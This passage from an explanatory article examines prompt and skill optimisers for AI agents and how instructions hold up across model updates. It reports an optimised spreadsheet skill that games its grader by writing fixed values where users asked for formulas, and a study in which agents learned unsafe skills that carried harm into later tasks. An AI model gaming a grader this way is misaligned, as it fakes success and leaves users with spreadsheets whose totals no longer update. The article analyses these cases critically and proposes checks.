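Most of the shrinkage probably comes from choosing the best of seven versions on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. Memorisation seems to explain little of it. Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", but when Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on those exact questions, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The memorised answers made the prompts longer but barely improved the scores.

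The useful part of the prompts was a handful of rules: put the answer first, support each claim with its own citation, check that the cited page supports it, and cite only pages in the collection. A careful editor might have written these rules without any search. When Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers and kept these rules, the shorter version achieved 57% of the full gain, although the estimate is uncertain because they tested it on only 100 tasks.

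A loop also needs informative feedback. GEPA's editor normally received separate comments on whether links worked, whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. When Lumer and colleagues reduced this feedback to a single number, the average change on new topics was a loss of 0.021 instead of a gain of 0.075. Each figure comes from only two optimisation runs, but a worse result makes sense because an editor can't tell from a score of 0.6 what to fix.

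### When there is little for a prompt to fix

Chess puzzles are a harder test for an optimiser, because a model that can't see the winning move gets little help from better wording. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tried six optimisers on eight models. All started from one sentence that told the model to find the single best move. These are some of the results on 559 unseen puzzles, averaged over three runs:

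| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | SIMBA | MIPROv2 | BootstrapFewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 33.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | no change | 30.1% | 23.2% |

SIMBA and MIPROv2 can change both the instruction and the examples in the prompt, while BootstrapFewShot only adds examples that the model has solved. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with SIMBA. Half the models had no statistically significant gain with any optimiser.

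Prompts produced by MIPROv2 and BootstrapFewShot scored lower than the starting prompt more often than not. Across all optimisers, 43 combinations had at least one run that produced a new prompt, and the average score fell in 16 of them. A one-sentence starting prompt should be easy to improve on, so these drops are a good reason to keep the original and test the new version against it.

### What optimisers change in agent tasks

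Most of these benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested GEPA, SkillOpt and a newer optimiser, SkillAdam, on longer ones: repairing computer systems through a command line, serving customers, and running business workflows. All three started from a hand-written skill that told the agent to check its work before declaring it finished. This is how the success rate changed, in percentage points:

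| Model | Optimiser | Command line | Customer service | Business workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GEPA | −1.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SkillOpt | −11.1 | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SkillAdam | −7.4 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | GEPA | no new skill | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6-Luna | SkillOpt | no new skill | −6.2 | +5.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | SkillAdam | +5.9 | −4.4 | +6.4 |

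Across all 16 new skills, success was on average 0.1 points higher than with the original. The large changes on command-line tasks are the least reliable, because that test had only 18 tasks with three runs each. The gains for GPT-6-Luna on business workflows are more interesting because all three optimisers produced them, but losses in customer service offset them.

The optimisers showed gains on their development sets. To see how much of this was luck, Zhou and colleagues simulated each optimiser's acceptance rule with candidates identical to the starting skill. In a single comparison, an identical copy scored higher than the original 24% to 41% of the time. For GEPA and SkillOpt with the DeepSeek model, unchanged candidates produced gains as large as the reported ones in 56% to 94% of simulations. The development sets had at most 30 tasks, so the optimisers could easily pick versions that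 scored well by luck.

A simple remedy is to accept a winning version only if it wins again in a second run. In the simulations, this cut the share of unchanged skills that were accepted to between 6% and 17%. It also rejected some good edits, keeping 55% to 94% of those that really solved two more development tasks.

The starting skill probably explains much of the difference from SkillOpt's own results. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a starting skill of only three words, SkillOpt and GEPA raised success on business workflows by 18 and 19 points, to about the level they had reached from the hand-written skill. On customer service, neither optimiser raised success, even from this weak start. An optimiser may therefore work well when nobody has written a skill yet, but do little to improve one that already works.

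The new skills also made agents use about 16% more input tokens. Skill length is only a small part of this. An agent works in turns, and its harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at each turn. Zhou and colleagues describe the total like this:

X = R × F + h × R(R − 1) / 2

Here R is the number of turns, F is the fixed text sent every turn, including the skill, and h is how much the conversation grows per turn. With 10,000 fixed tokens and 1,000 new ones per turn, 20 turns use 390,000 input tokens and 22 turns use 451,000, so 10% more turns use 16% more tokens. In the real runs, the increase was about 14% to 16%.

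The extra turns came from the kind of rules the editors wrote. Of 97 edits, 91 made the skill longer. About half of the added rules were instructions to check something again, and none were instructions to read less. Some rules also made agents carry out changes one at a time. This can be sensible, because two changes made in the same turn may overwrite each other. But an acceptance rule that counts only successes doesn't take the extra turns into account.

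Zhou and colleagues recommend that an optimiser penalise edits that add turns, allow its editor to remove or combine rules, and report back how many turns and tokens earlier edits added. These suggestions are reasonable but still need testing in a working optimiser.

### The loop keeps what the grader rewards

One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet rules shows how an optimiser can tailor a skill to the grader instead of the user. The benchmark's grader reads the values in the cells, so the optimised skill scores higher because it has the agent write calculated values instead of formulas, even if the request mentions formulas. In the accounts office, someone who corrected a receipt in the spreadsheet would still see the old total, because no formula would update it.

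Agents can also learn unsafe behavior by trial and error. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately mixed harmful requests into the tasks that agents learned from. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them carried the harm into later harmless tasks.

More tasks or a stricter significance test won't fix a grader that checks the wrong thing, because the unwanted behaviour will reliably score better. The office could add a check that totals are formulas and fail any run that sends data outside the company. Somebody should also read the final skill before anyone uses it. The skill is under 2,000 tokens, so reading it takes a few minutes, and anyone who works with the spreadsheets would notice an instruction to replace formulas with fixed values.

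### What people still have to supply

Prompt2Skill tries to improve a skill without human examples. It starts from a description of the task, such as "answer questions about a Wikipedia passage", and a model works out the input, the expected answer and how to grade it. It then looks for suitable public datasets, or writes its own practice questions, and improves the skill on them. Ni and colleagues report an average gain of 10.8 points over using no skill, across four kinds of task and five models.

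This works best when the description and public data contain enough to define a good answer. Ni and colleagues distinguish their program's grader, which reflects the program's interpretation of the request, from the standard the user has in mind. For expense claims, the program could find or invent thousands of receipts, but it could not discover that this office requires approval for meals above 40 euros. It would have to guess a limit, and its grader would then reward the agent for applying the wrong limit.

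The office therefore still has to supply its own rules, a set of real claims with correct results, and a grader that covers everything it cares about. It also has to decide which regressions are unacceptable and keep some claims from the optimiser for a final test. SkillOpt's score on SpreadsheetBench rose with the number of training examples, from 47.5 with a single example to 69.0 with a fifth of the training set and 78.0 with all of it.

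Fifty claims are probably too few. If the office used 20 for training, 15 for selection and 15 for the final test, a skill that passes 70% of claims would fail only four or five in the selection set. SAGE needs at least five wins to accept an edit at the 5% threshold, so even an edit that fixed every failure might not pass. A looser rule would accept more edits, but many would pass by luck. For the expenses skill, a person who reads the 15 failures and fixes their causes will probably do better than the software. The invoice skill is a better candidate for automatic improvement if the office has several hundred invoices from past years and a record of which ones were wrong.

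## Does an instruction tested on one model work on another?

Suppose the accounts office has tested its expenses skill and is happy with the results. A colleague wants to use the same file with a cheaper model, and the provider plans to withdraw the current model in the spring. The test results may not apply to another model, even if the skill's wording stays the same.

### The same skills in nine combinations

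In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng and colleagues also tested this directly. They combined three models with three harnesses and gave all nine combinations the same 87 SkillsBench tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times with the benchmark's skills and three times without, which makes 4,698 runs:

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
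|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 42.2% | 54.0% | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 30.7% | 47.9% | +17.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 24.1% | 43.7% | +19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Codex | 34.1% | 44.4% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenClaw | 35.6% | 50.2% | +14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode | 36.4% | 48.3% | +11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Codex | 2.3% | 6.9% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | OpenClaw | 3.4% | 17.2% | +13.8 |
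| Qwen3.5-27B | OpenCode | 13.4% | 24.5% | +11.1 |

The skills helped on average in every combination, but the gain ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, because only the runs with skills included a request to consult the skills.

The choice of harness can matter as much as the skills. GPT-5.5 did about as well without skills in Codex as it did with them in OpenCode. The weakest model, Qwen, gained less from the skills than GPT-5.5 in every harness, although it had far more room to improve.

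On 32 of the 87 tasks (37%), the skills raised the pass rate in at least one combination and lowered it in at least one other. That count is weak evidence of real reversals, because each pass rate comes from only three runs. If a skill doubled the true pass rate from 30% to 60% in all nine combinations, the measured rate would still be lower with the skill in at least one of them about two thirds of the time, by chance.

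The run logs give better evidence about the exam-scheduling task. DeepSeek in Codex always passed it without skills and never finished in time with them. The task allowed any method, but the skills favoured integer programming, in which a solver searches for the best whole-number solution to a set of equations. In one run without the skills, DeepSeek started with a rough timetable and improved it through small changes. In one run with them, it left some coefficients out of its formula, fixed the mistake, and then got stuck debugging the search.

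GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run, its solver also stopped before finishing, but GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method, kept a timetable that met the rules and checked the final files. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a recommended procedure can hinder a model that can't carry it out or adapt it. A line such as "if the solver hasn't finished in ten minutes, use any method that meets the rules" might have helped DeepSeek and probably wouldn't have hurt GPT-5.5.

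### How much of a skill's benefit carries over

The SkillOpt experiments include another useful comparison. Yang and colleagues gave seven models the same human-written skill for each benchmark. These are the changes in score, compared with no skill, on spreadsheet tasks and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores:

| Model | Spreadsheets | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +31.1 | +8.2 |
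| GPT-5.4 | +17.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +6.8 | −16.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +18.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +10.0 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +6.1 | −14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +7.1 | −2.2 |

The spreadsheet skill helped every model, but the ALFWorld skill helped only GPT-5.5. With 134 test tasks, the margin of error for a difference is about 11 points, so the three largest losses are probably real. GPT-5.4-mini failed 22 more tasks with the ALFWorld skill than without it, which an author who tested the skill only on GPT-5.5 would have had no reason to expect.

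The other models could still benefit from a skill for these chores. When SkillOpt trained a separate skill for each model, all seven improved on ALFWorld, by 11.9 to 50.7 points.

Yang and colleagues also moved some of the trained skills to another model or harness without further changes. The share of the benefit that carries over is:

share kept = (score with moved skill − score without a skill) / (score with a skill trained there − score without a skill)

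In the last four rows of this table, the model is GPT-5.5 and only the harness changes:

| Trained on | Moved to | Task | Gain with moved skill | Gain with skill trained there | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | +9.4 | +11.4 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | +3.0 | +19.0 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Maths | +4.5 | +18.1 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Maths | +5.6 | +4.0 | 140% |
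| Codex | Claude Code | Spreadsheets | +59.7 | +58.3 | 102% |
| Claude Code | Codex | Spreadsheets | +43.6 | +57.5 | 76% |
| Codex | Claude Code | Maths | +1.6 | +15.7 | 10% |
| Claude Code | Codex | Maths | +12.8 | +43.2 | 30% |

Every moved skill scored higher than no skill, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but some of the gains are tiny. Judging by the scores, the maths test probably had about 125 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is two questions. The 140% in the fourth row also comes from a difference of only two questions.

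The optimiser fitted the spreadsheet skill to GPT-5.4 during training, and the skill was much less useful to the weaker GPT-5.4-nano than the human-written one, giving it 3.0 points rather than 18.3.

The large gains seen when the spreadsheet skill was moved between harnesses may be weak evidence that it helps with ordinary work. The grader stays the same when the harness changes, so a rule that suits the grader, such as writing calculated values instead of formulas, still raises the score.

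A skill trained on one set of competition maths problems also added only 1.3 to 3.7 points on another set. None of these tests covered moving a skill to a newer model, which is the change most authors will face.

### What an update can break

Before SkillOpt, a different team, Yang and colleagues, studied updates within a model family in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024, and on three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They checked the same requirements on each version, both where the prompt stated them and where it didn't.

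Most requirements held steady or improved after an update, but 22.9% of the results got worse. Among unstated requirements, 5.9% lost more than 20 percentage points, almost twice the share for stated ones. Even the small update from the May to the August version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers can skim.

Stating a requirement makes a new version of a model more likely to meet it, but does not guarantee it. If the requirement is unstated, a model meets it only because of its default behaviour, which can change whenever the developer trains a new version. Meeting a stated requirement depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, which developers deliberately try to improve.

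If a prompt leaves out 20 requirements that matter to its author, then at a rate of 5.9%, each update would make the model much worse at meeting about one of them. The author may not notice, because people rarely test for requirements they never wrote down. The models in this study are old, so the exact rate may be different now.

Models follow a smaller share of requirements when the list is long, so adding all 20 to the prompt isn't a good solution. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the full list outside the prompt, testing every requirement whenever the model changes, and then choosing again which ones to state in the prompt.

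### How instructions go out of date

An instruction can become unnecessary because newer models do the right thing without it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt limited code comments to one short line because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones, but some complex code needs a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments and style of the surrounding code.

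Anthropic doesn't give the scores, and tests of whether code works could miss a change in its style. The old rules also still seem useful for weaker models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 514 with the memory feature off. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get a 2,094-word prompt with every rule intact. A team that uses both strong and weak models may therefore need two versions of a file.

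Tools change as well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists an older computer-control tool that now returns an error on every platform except Amazon Bedrock. An error is easy to notice, but a skill written for another version of a library can do harm less visibly, as some did in SWE-Skills-Bench.

Wording that corrected a fault in an old model can overcorrect a new one, as the capital letters in old tool instructions did. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to check their answers, but says to remove such lines for Opus 5, which already checks its work well and can waste time and tokens on extra checks if told to do so. A long instruction against bullet points can remove useful structure from the answers of Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting.

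Other lines stop working. "Answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Fable 5.1 from reasoning before its answer. In Anthropic's tests, a line like this stopped Fable 5.2 from reasoning only when the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, was low. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a developer who relied on that line and set a low limit might now get no answer.

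OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to the text in skills and AGENTS.md files, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends reviewing these files, and suggests telling the model to name the skill and quote the relevant line whenever a skill makes it pause.

Much of the developers' advice is to write less. Microsoft (2026) recommends deleting rules like "Follow best practices" from old instruction files, or replacing them with a specific local standard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that short prompts that describe the desired outcome usually work better than prompts that detail the process.

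But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 gained 12 to 20 points from skills, many of which describe a process in detail. They probably helped because they often contain specialist methods the model doesn't know, such as the official formula for estimating flood risk. An author who follows the general advice and deletes every procedure could lose the useful ones too.

These companies know their models well, but they rarely publish the results behind such advice, so the advice is most useful as a list of things to test. Anthropic says that when its guide links a technique to a particular model, developers should test the technique before using it on another model.

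### Abilities and preferences

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of skill. A capability uplift skill helps a model do something it can't do reliably, such as producing a certain kind of document. An encoded preference skill describes how a team wants a job done when the model can already do each step. An example is reviewing a confidentiality agreement against the team's own criteria.

The distinction helps predict how long a skill will stay useful. A better model may pass the tests without an ability skill, a sign that the skill is no longer needed. A preference skill lasts longer, because even a more capable model has to be given a particular office's decisions.

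Many skills contain both kinds of instruction, so it makes sense to go through them line by line. The accounts office might sort its expenses skill like this:

| Line | Kind | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a script to extract the text of each receipt | Ability | The model reads photographed receipts reliably by itself |
| Save the fields in a separate file before building the spreadsheet | Ability | Results are as good without this step |
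| Mark meals above 40 euros | Preference | The office changes its limit |
| Enter "unreadable" instead of guessing | Preference | The office decides on another way to handle these receipts |

The second line may be worth keeping even if it no longer improves the results, because the saved file lets a person trace an error.

Tests can't reveal an outdated preference if they contain it too. If the office raises its meal limit to 50 euros but nobody updates the skill or the tests, the skill will keep passing with the wrong limit. Somebody has to compare the skill file with the current policy from time to time.

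### A maintenance routine

The office needs a record of what it tested. An invented entry might look like this:

```
Skill: claim-expenses, version 7
Model: claude-opus-5-5, effort medium
Harness: Claude Code, build of 1 December
Tested: 4 December 2026, on 50 claims
Passed: 40 with the full skill, 20 with the office rules only
```

The "office rules only" condition is a short prompt that contains the meal limit and the office's other preferences but no procedure. It is a better baseline here than an empty prompt because no model can correctly handle a claim that depends on the meal limit unless the prompt states the limit.

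Suppose the office then tries a new model on the same 50 claims:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Office rules only | 20 passed | 42 passed |
| Full skill | 40 passed | 43 passed |

If the office had tested only the full skill, the rise from 40 to 43 would have suggested that the skill still worked as well as ever. The other row shows that the procedure hardly matters any more:

change in benefit = (43 − 42) − (40 − 20) = −19 claims

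The office can probably now delete most of the procedure for this model, but colleagues who still use the old model need it.

A routine for keeping instructions up to date could have these steps:

1. Record the exact model, harness, settings and test results for every version of an instruction.
2. Choose a fixed model version if the provider offers one. Rerun a few cases every month anyway, because the provider may change the model without notice.
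3. When the model, the harness or a tool changes, rerun the tests before editing the instruction. Otherwise it is hard to tell which change caused a difference.
4. Run the same cases without the instruction, or with only the office's own rules.
5. Delete one group of unhelpful lines at a time and test again.
6. Keep the old version, along with the tests for every deleted line.

Settings need attention in step 3 because defaults can differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so a developer who changes only the model's name would also change the amount of reasoning. OpenAI advises keeping the same effort setting when migrating, if the new model supports it.

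The tests in step 6 matter because deleting a line leaves its requirement unstated. The current model may still meet that requirement every time, but the next update is more likely to break it than if the line had stayed. If a test fails later, the office can put the line back. Rules that would be serious to break should stay whatever the tests show.

Comparing the two conditions on a new model takes only 20 runs for a small skill with ten test cases. An office that downloads a skill should run this comparison before relying on it, unless the author has published results for the same model and harness. Cheng and colleagues recommend that authors publish the tasks and configurations they tested, so that users can judge what to retest.
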